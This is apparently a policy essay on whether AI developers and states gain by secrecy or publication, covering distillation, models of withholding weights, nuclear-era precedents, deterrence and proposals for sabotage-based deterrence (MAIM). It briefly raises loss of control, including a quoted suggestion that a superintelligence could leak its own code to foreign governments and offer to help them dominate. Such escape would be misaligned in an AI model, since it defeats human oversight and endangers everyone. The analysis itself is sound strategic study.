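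A developer can also train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek's paper on R1 tests distillation against the paper's own training method, using a small model of 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47 per cent of the problems from a hard mathematics competition when trained directly with that method, and 73 per cent when trained instead on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had produced mainly with R1. A developer with few chips may therefore learn more from a rival model's answers than from the rival's papers.

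Distillation is hard to prevent because a company has to show customers its model's answers in order to sell them, though it can hide the model's reasoning and ban suspicious accounts. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models. It suggested that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and @IT reports that 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. OpenAI and Google were among them, so at least two companies with secrets to protect did not want a general restriction on open models.

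### How computing power limits imitation

Some open models are free to download but expensive to run. The larger version of gpt-oss fits on a single high-end graphics chip, but Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. People without these chips can rent them, often cheaply. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated cyberattacks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

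Training a new model takes far more computing power, which a published method does not supply. Even so, Chinese developers have matched or nearly matched slightly older American models using surprisingly little computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained the May 2025 version of R1 with about an eighth of the computation Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and R1 reached the same score three months later. Moonshot used perhaps an eleventh of GPT-5's computation for Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after it.

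If Aschenbrenner is right about how fast algorithms improve, a developer with an eighth of the computation should take almost two years to catch up, but DeepSeek took three months. It may have had better methods than Anthropic or trained on other models' answers. The benchmarks could also overstate R1's ability, or the estimates of computation could be badly wrong.

Matching last year's model cheaply is also easier than overtaking the current best one. When DeepSeek publishes a more efficient method, American companies can use it too, and on many more chips. The laggard's papers may therefore help the leader more than they help other laggards, even if the leader publishes nothing.

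The American government relies on this limit when it restricts chip sales to China. The controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but as Commey points out, they can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained. In January 2026 the government loosened the controls slightly. It now reviews licence applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

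### Commey's model of withholding

Commey's model turns counterfactual possession into a number. A developer has finished a model that both attackers and defenders could use, and has to decide whether to release its weights. If it withholds them, each group looks for an adequate substitute by any available route, including theft, distillation, its own research or a foreign release. A group with a yearly rate of λ waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of having a substitute within t years is

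1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's main example, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year. Defenders, including small organisations with little money and volunteers who maintain free software, find them at a rate of 0.70.

| | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait if the developer withholds the weights | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
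| Chance of a substitute within a year | 61% | 50% |
| Percentage points that immediate release adds to that chance | 39 | 50 |

Releasing the weights would cut both waits to zero, so withholding them delays the defenders, on average, about four and a half months longer than the adversaries. The defenders would still find a substitute first in 42 per cent of cases.

If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up. Suppose the adversaries' rate of 0.95 comes from their own research (0.45), distillation (0.3) and theft (0.2). If the developer stops the theft by making its computers impossible to break into, the adversaries' rate falls to 0.75 and their average wait grows from about 12.6 months to 16, a gain of only a few months for the developer.

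After the intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face had some trouble of the kind Commey describes. Its engineers tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of what the attacking agents had done. The first models they tried were commercial ones with full safeguards, unlike the attacking agents, which had worked under reduced safeguards. These models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The engineers finished the job with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. The case illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence, since nobody has measured how often commercial models refuse such work or how much GLM-5.2 helped.

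Even when defenders wait longer than adversaries, that alone does not justify releasing the weights. Release also helps casual attackers, who have few other ways to get a capable model, and nobody can take weights back once people have copied them. With Commey's main values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights with safeguards 1.72 years later. He warns against reading this as advice, because the best delay is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

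A head start helps defenders only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute. In the main example, defenders typically need about five months, and a one-year head start succeeds 70 per cent of the time. It succeeds only 11 per cent of the time if defenders need two years on average and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of four a year.

Commey says that all these rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured how long either group needs to find a substitute, and the lag of open-weight models can't be used instead, because a model's release date doesn't show when a particular group could use it. Other values reverse the result. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, immediate release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' chance of having a capable model within a year. Commey also compared the policies under 2,048 combinations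 of assumptions. Keeping the weights closed was best in 18 per cent of them, but this share ranged from 8 to 32 per cent as he narrowed or widened the ranges of values.

### What a race between states would change

Commey models the misuse of a finished AI system, and assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't. Birch also needs to know how to build the next system, which it can't learn from Alder's current weights. To describe a race, Commey's model would have to include the rate at which Birch reproduces methods, and let each method it acquires speed up its search for the next. It would also have to count Birch's chips, since stolen methods are of little use without them.

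The groups in the model also search without reacting to each other. In a race, Birch might respond to Alder's secrecy by recruiting more spies or starting a crash programme, so secrecy could raise the rate that Alder hopes to keep low. The model covers only who possesses what, so it leaves out each side's beliefs about the other, including fear of a hidden lead.

In a race, the length of Birch's delay matters more than the comparison between adversaries and defenders. Suppose Alder needs six months for safety work and Birch finds substitutes for Alder's methods at the adversaries' rate of 0.95. Birch then has a 38 per cent chance of getting what it needs before Alder has finished, even if everyone else takes much longer. At a rate of 0.3, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Secrecy could therefore protect the leader's safety margin against a rival with few other ways to get the methods, but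 do little against one with good spies and engineers.

A government that can afford a race to superintelligence will probably have both, so Alder's secrecy might delay universities and independent safety researchers for longer than it delays Birch. Kokotajlo has a similar fear about the American public. Alder might still reasonably choose secrecy, because six months without a close competitor could be worth more than several years of outside help. But it would certainly lose that help, and whether it gained the six months would depend on a rate that nobody has measured.

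## Would the first to build superintelligence gain lasting dominance?

Secrecy about AI is most valuable if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently. The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which gave the United States little power to coerce other states. AI could be different, because a system that speeds up AI research might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. But the leader would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons, and there are good reasons to doubt that it could reliably neutralise them.

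### Racing a bomb that did not exist

American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. His warning also supported his request for a faster programme.

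By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Groves would not rely on this, because failing to see a bomb project doesn't prove there isn't one. Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the team captured papers in Strasbourg that its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

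The Manhattan Project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos over the news. By then the government was preparing to use the bomb against Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Shortly after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it. The team took a significant part of the world's radium supply without telling the Soviets.

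Accurate information about Germany did not stop the American programme, because the Americans had found other reasons to want a bomb. Openness about progress may likewise fail to end a race. Rendall and colleagues see something like Compton's mistake in current American talk of a race with China. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

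### The American monopoly

Between August 1945 and August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and very few Americans knew how many. Senator Brien McMahon, the Atomic Energy Act's main author, complained in a 1949 speech that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

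The Department of Energy eventually released the figures in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. NRDC's unofficial count, *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, is higher but shows similar growth.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, NRDC count | Total explosive power, official (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
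| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

Even these numbers may overstate how ready the force was. Early in 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled.

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote soon after the war that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any country's ability to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned his speech.

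The small stockpile was one reason for restraint. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected about 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore respond to an attack by invading Western Europe, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

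Truman also considered the bomb a weapon for destroying civilians, to be used only as a last resort. Soviet diplomats had little reason to believe that he would destroy Moscow over a dispute about elections in eastern Europe. And the Americans did not expect a Soviet bomb before about 1953, so they did not think time was short.

By 1960 the United States had 18,638 nuclear weapons, about 110 times as many as in 1949, but the Soviet Union could then retaliate. The United States could have safely threatened to destroy the Soviet Union while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't have enough of them at the time.

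A state with a monopoly on superintelligence might not face the same shortage. It could run as many copies of the system as its chips allowed, whereas the Americans had to produce the explosive material for every bomb. But the state would still have to manufacture any new weapons those copies designed.

### How a short lead could grow

The argument that AI is different depends on an intelligence explosion. If the feedback loop between AI and AI research keeps speeding up progress, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability.

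Suppose that Alder, the leading project in the earlier examples, is three months ahead of Birch. If capability doubles every six months, Alder's system is always about 1.4 times as capable as Birch's. Now suppose instead that Alder's progress accelerates towards some date T, so that at time t

capability = 1 / (T − t)

and that Birch follows the same path three months later. A year before T, Alder is 1.25 times as capable as Birch. A month before T it is four times as capable, and a week before T about fourteen times.

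No real system could follow this formula all the way to T, where capability becomes infinite. Once Alder's progress slowed, Birch would begin to catch up, and if both had the same limit, Birch would draw level three months after Alder reached it. Alder would gain lasting dominance only if it used the short period when it was far ahead to disarm Birch or stop its project, which it might hesitate to do, as Truman did.

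Many researchers take the possibility of such acceleration seriously, though their opinions concern a situation nobody has seen. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The evidence from 2026 is suggestive but limited. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a feedback loop are arguably visible, because coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI. These agents are AI systems that write and run programs largely on their own. Rendall and colleagues cite *PostTrainBench*, a test from March 2026 of whether agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. It gave each agent ten hours on a single chip to improve a small model. The agents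 made real progress but usually fell well short of the versions produced by the models' developers, though newer agents may do better.

AI agents that save engineers time will create runaway progress only if each improvement speeds up the next by more than the remaining problems slow it down. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this will happen, because good ideas get harder to find and research runs into physical bottlenecks. For example, an AI company could automate nearly all its programming and still have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

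### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

Even a huge lead in AI might not let one nuclear power dominate another. The political scientist James Fearon makes this case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

Before nuclear weapons, a country could usually destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its forces. A nuclear state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and it has kept them despite America's much larger arsenal. Alder's country would face the same problem on a larger scale if AI made it enormously rich.

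Fearon thinks the leader could escape this only with a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed essentially all of the enemy's weapons. A first strike would require thousands of steps to go right together, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. If Birch's country has 200 hidden launchers and Alder's has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per launcher, it rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation. Alder's government also could not be sure which figure was right.

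Birch's country could make the attack harder still. It could build decoys, further isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and let commanders make some choices by tossing a coin. Even a superintelligence would lack the information to predict the result. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, China could put its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and Russia could use Lake Baikal, where enemy ships couldn't reach them.

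A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a country can deliver bombs without missiles. Drug smugglers get large cargoes past determined governments, and Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. Fearon thinks only something close to universal mind control could reliably block every route.

Fearon accepts that AI could shift the balance of power. China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could shut down an enemy's military communications while protecting its own might win conventional battles easily, at least for a while. But if the leader threatened anything vital to a nuclear state, that state could raise the risk of nuclear war until the leader backed down. Fearon compares this to an auction in which the country that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

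Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. People asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain of Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't refute his more specific argument that an attacker would lack information and couldn't test a first strike. Those limits would apply to a very intelligent attacker too.

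Timing may be the greater weakness in Fearon's argument. Birch's country could need years to build decoys or move submarines, while Alder's lead might become decisive within weeks. Alder's country would also need time to build sensors and missiles, but it could choose when to start, and Birch's country might not notice. Fearon's conclusion is therefore most convincing for states that make their forces harder to destroy before anyone builds superintelligence. It does not apply to the many countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

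Even if he is right, governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warn that a state might attack because it feared losing its deterrent, even if its rival could not have destroyed that deterrent.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence could gain dominance. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give that state a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

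If both premises are true, Birch's government will see Alder's project as a threat to its existence. It can keep up by stealing Alder's research, in which case Alder gains no lasting lead. If Alder's security prevents this, Birch's government may attack the data centres and chip factories before the system is finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike and hope that Alder's government would not respond with nuclear weapons.

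Katzke and Futerman see three ways for Alder to avoid both outcomes:

- Birch's government might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and Alder has no need to race either.
- Alder might hide how far it has got. Katzke and Futerman think that building work, energy use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- Birch might think it could still win. That requires such a close race that Alder would have no time for safety work.

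Hiding may be easier than they suggest. Satellites can show that Alder has a large data centre, but not how capable the model inside it is. Still, Birch's government might assume the worst about a large data centre it could not inspect.

Losing control of a system would also be more dangerous if the system were powerful enough to give its builders a decisive advantage. A machine that could defeat every army would be a catastrophe for its own builders if it pursued goals they did not intend. Such an advantage probably requires very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop better controls.

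A controlled system would not necessarily protect democracy either. If Alder's system were stronger than any foreign military, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature. Americans who race to save the world from dictatorship might therefore make one possible in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Each state would most like both to hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake, since a state would then always do best to hold back.) Let p be the chance that Birch holds back. Alder should hold back too if

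10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p)

which means that p must be at least one in nine, or about 11 per cent. On these figures Alder's government could accept quite unreliable inspection. But the figures are only illustrative. If joint restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, Alder has to be at least 50 per cent confident. If racing alone is worth more than joint restraint, as it would be to a government that wanted to dominate, no amount of confidence is enough.

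Another of their examples shows how a government that cares only about survival might still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will therefore build. To prevent this, an agreement would have to convince it that the chance of a secret Chinese project was below 10 per cent, and papers from Chinese laboratories could not do that.

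The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who are confident that superintelligence would bring dominance. A government that thought such dominance only a remote possibility might see less danger of attack, and might race as insurance.

### Losing the race, starting a war, losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue against racing without assuming that the winner would dominate. They warn that a country that starts a race may lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of its AI. Two of these dangers overlap with those in *The Manhattan Trap*.

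The United States is not guaranteed to win a race, and starting one might push China, which some argue is not yet racing, into competing.

A race could also make war more likely before anyone built superintelligence. A state that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation during the Cold War. Both sides might also enter a crisis overconfident, one because it had secretly broken into its rival's computers and the other because it did not know about the break-in. Rendall and colleagues are particularly worried about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is claimed by China as its territory.

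Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially the worst danger, because the whole world could suffer from it. A single careless project could cause it, and a 2020 study counted 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence. Secrecy might not contain a superintelligence. They quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it could send its own code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

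Slowing down to avoid the third danger makes the first more likely, so Rendall and colleagues' advice not to race is much easier to follow if they are right about China. They acknowledge that China's position could change.

### What each answer implies for publishing

If superintelligence would bring dominance, publishing methods lowers Alder's chance of dominating and makes it harder for anyone to dominate. Aschenbrenner would count this as a loss because he wants a democratic alliance to win, while people who distrust any monopolist would count it as the main benefit. In the accelerating example above, if publication cut Alder's lead from three months to one week, Alder would be only twice as capable as Birch a week before T, instead of fourteen times as capable. But Alder would have to publish almost immediately, when it had the most to gain from secrecy.

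If Fearon is right, secrecy protects much less. In the first section's example, Birch was safe from domination as long as Alder's lead, *g*, was shorter than *d*. Against a well-prepared nuclear power, *d* would be practically infinite, so no realistic lead would let Alder dominate, and Birch would be safe even without Alder's papers. Publishing them could still deprive Alder of the time it needed for safety work, but Alder could also let Birch overtake it, because it could survive coming second.

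Fearon's view still leaves a reason for some secrecy, because he is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. That is a stronger reason to withhold model weights and detailed accounts of how to remove safeguards than to withhold training recipes.

Sharing safety techniques makes sense whether or not superintelligence would bring dominance. Rendall and colleagues add that sharing them would signal a wish to avoid a race. They point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

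## Can rivals deter each other if they cannot see each other's research?

A government can deter a rival from doing something only if it would probably notice the rival doing it. An advance in AI research is harder to notice than an invasion because it may consist of a few pages of code. Some American writers nevertheless want states to hold one another back from superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Their critics reply that governments would often misjudge which projects were close. Publication could correct some of these mistakes, but it could also give a frightened government the proof it was waiting for before attacking.

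### What nuclear deterrence needs

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by making the consequences too harmful or success too unlikely. Deterrence between nuclear states depends on four conditions. Each state has to know roughly what the other's weapons can do, believe that the other might use them, and recognise what would trigger their use, such as an invasion. Enough weapons also have to survive a surprise attack for the victim to retaliate.

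American debate in the 1950s often neglected the last condition and concentrated on matching Soviet bombers and missiles. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 RAND paper by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, explained why equal numbers were not enough. One outdated atomic bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground, so even a large force might not deter an attack if it was unprotected. Later, satellites let each side roughly count the other's weapons, and submarines kept some of each side's weapons safe.

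If Fearon is right that enough of those weapons would survive, they would still protect a country whose rival built superintelligence first. Birch, the trailing project in the earlier examples, could then accept Alder finishing first. But if Birch's government doubts that its weapons would survive, it may want to stop Alder before it finishes.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on that fear. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

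They expect Birch's government to disable Alder's project, secretly if possible and by open attack if necessary, rather than risk either domination or a loss of control. Alder's government can foresee this, so it has little reason to begin an all-out bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states already deter each other, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments tell each other which activities would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and observe each other's projects, eventually with inspections. They also class research ideas as sensitive information, so the openness they want covers progress but not methods.

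Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that under MAIM a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it finishes, rather than to retaliate after an attack as under MAD. They argue that the threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

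### Is the threat believable?

Under MAD, a state that suspected an attack could wait fairly safely, because it could still retaliate afterwards. A state that waits under MAIM may lose its chance to stop its rival. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. Birch's threat would then weaken as Alder advanced, so Birch would do best to attack early, when it had the least evidence of what Alder was building.

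MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But Alder can hardly leave its data centres open to sabotage by Birch and still keep its methods from Birch's spies, as Aschenbrenner wants.

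Birch would also have trouble demonstrating its ability to attack Alder's data centres. A missile test proves that a missile works, but Alder would repair any weakness that Birch exposed. Alder might therefore underestimate the threat. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues don't find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier work depends on very large sites and on fragile supply chains, which a powerful state could block for months or years.

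Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter Alder. The same RAND analysts argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose Alder values superintelligence at 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. Going ahead is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 to Alder, while giving up is worth nothing. Sabotage alone would deter Alder only if it worked more than 95 per cent of the time. If Birch also inflicted a loss of 10 whenever it stopped the project, going ahead would be worth −4, and Alder would give up.

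The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would mostly cause delays. It reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. The exercises are a small sample, but if they are a fair guide, Birch would have to threaten something besides the project itself, and a limited act of sabotage could then grow into a war. MIRI concedes that cautious leaders might give up at lower odds than a calculation like the one above suggests.

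Hendrycks and Khoja think that threats would be useful even against a state that continued its bid for dominance. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is plausible, but it suggests only that threats would slow the bid, and MAIM is supposed to prevent it.

### Striking the wrong project

Choosing a trigger is the hardest part of deterrence. Hendrycks proposes using an "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. But researchers will probably hand over their work to AI gradually, so it may be hard to say when a project crossed the line. MIRI adds that a model built for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, so even a project with harmless aims could approach the line.

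Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but nobody has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. That uncertainty may make rivals careful. However, everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a state may not know whether a rival has carried out forbidden AI research, and a state in that position is likely to make mistakes.

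The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes two such mistakes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake a national cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing while China built superintelligence.

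Arnold thinks governments would make these mistakes partly because they watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them. Governments would also have to follow many laboratories, some spread over several sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than they could confirm it.

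Suppose that 10 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance and 90 are harmless. Birch's intelligence service raises the alarm about 8 of the 10, but also about 18 of the 90, so only 8 of its 26 alarms, or 31 per cent, are genuine. If Birch's government counts being dominated as a loss of 100, and an attack that is certain to work as a loss of 20, it should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 20 per cent. It would therefore attack after every alarm, striking 18 harmless projects and missing 2 dangerous ones.

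Arnold also fears that each side would expect the other to reason this way, and would attack first to avoid being the victim.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that it would be just as dangerous in any race to superintelligence. This is a good reply to those who blame MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work, since the threat of sabotage still depends on information that governments may not have. Announcing a policy of sabotage could also make officials quicker to act on a doubtful alarm.

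They also dispute Arnold's worry about speed. They say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, though another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. If Birch's government needed three months to become confident and one more to act, it could stop a six-month recursion but not a six-week one.

In the long run, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on inspections, which they think states will accept only if they have a strong reason, such as the threat of sabotage. MIRI finds this circular, because a state has to threaten sabotage to get inspections but can't tell when to carry out the threat without them. Spying might supply enough information at first. MIRI would rather set the trigger for sabotage much earlier, at an activity that is easier to detect, such as making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one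 place. It accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

### A visible data centre and a hidden advance

Suppose that a project using existing methods would need about 400,000 chips to automate AI research completely. Alder's country has two sites. At the first, which satellites can see, a company is installing 200,000 chips to run an AI assistant for the public. At the second, an older laboratory with 50,000 chips, Alder's researchers discover a method that needs only a tenth as much computing power.

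The old laboratory can now do what would previously have taken 500,000 chips, so it has crossed the danger line. The new site isn't doing any research. Birch's analysts know only the older methods, so they think the new site is halfway to the line and the old laboratory an eighth of the way.

If Birch's government attacks the new site, it will cut off a public service and leave the dangerous project running. Alder's government will see an unprovoked attack and may retaliate or hurry to finish the project. If Birch's government waits for the new site to double in size, it will still be watching that site when Alder finishes the project elsewhere.

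Better satellites wouldn't help Birch much, because the new method doesn't change what Alder's laboratory looks like from above. A spy inside might help, but could probably report how the method worked as well as whether it did. Arnold makes a similar point, that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. Alder would therefore have good reason to hunt down Birch's spies, even if Birch only wanted reassurance.

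An earlier trigger would have to leave a wide margin for discoveries like this one. States would have to set the limit at 40,000 chips instead of 400,000 to guard against a tenfold improvement, and that limit would cover many harmless data centres, including the one that runs the public assistant.

### What publication would change

Alder could publish the old laboratory's test results but not its method. Birch's analysts would then know which site was important, and the public assistant would be safer from attack. The analysts would also know that Alder had crossed the line.

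Such knowledge can make an attack more or less likely, depending on what Birch's government would have done without it. If publication lets Birch's analysts recognise 9 of the 10 dangerous projects among the earlier 100, and raise only 3 false alarms, 75 per cent of alarms are genuine. If an attack costs 20, Birch's government was already striking on suspicion, and better information reduces attacks from 26 to 12. But if an attack costs 40, it should strike only when it is more than 40 per cent sure that a project is dangerous. It was never that sure before publication, so it attacked no projects, but afterwards it attacks 12.

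Publication can therefore restrain a government that would act on rumours and provoke one that is waiting for proof. The example leaves out deterrence, which favours MAIM. If Alder's government expected everyone to find out about a bid for dominance, it might not start one, and fewer than 10 in every 100 projects would be dangerous.

But that works only if Alder can't choose what to publish. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, but a state under threat of sabotage would rather look weak. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. They could also stop publishing their most important results. Birch's analysts might notice a sudden silence, as Flerov did in 1942, but the leading American companies already keep most of their new training methods secret, so the analysts could easily miss a few more missing papers.

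Open models do provide some evidence. Arnold notes that they make Chinese progress easier to follow, while lax security makes American laboratories easier for China to spy on. The United States might therefore learn about China mostly from what Chinese companies choose to release, while China might learn about the United States mostly from spying. R1 shows the limits of relying on releases. American officials learned of the advance only once the model was finished, apparently without warning from their own intelligence agencies. R1 was also roughly level with models that Americans already had. A release that revealed a large Chinese lead could have caused a much more dangerous reaction.

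If the method itself were published and Birch also had 200,000 chips, Birch could do what would previously have taken two million, so it would cross the line too. It might no longer fear domination, but both countries, and any other with 40,000 chips, could now carry out the kind of research MAIM is meant to prevent. Governments that count chips to find dangerous projects would also have to watch sites a tenth as large as before.

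Some analysts favour strategies that depend less on judging a rival's progress correctly. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each avoids falling far behind and protects itself against sabotage and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

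Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that lets one country dominate the rest. If he is right, Birch's government can tolerate considerable uncertainty about Alder. If it instead expected a sudden, decisive lead, Alder's promises would not reassure it, and Alder's better-protected data centres would alarm it.

### Would a faster race be clearer?

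In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long, gradual approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the main danger, because she argues that governments are most likely to misjudge one another in the uncertain years before it arrives. She compares those years to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress, could make war less likely.

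She assumes that governments and competing companies can see published test results, the scale of training and similar signs of capability, while developers keep their designs and data private. She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise, and might avoid some crises if their predictions agreed. She proposes that states and companies run their own systems rather than share one, and agree on common ways of testing them.

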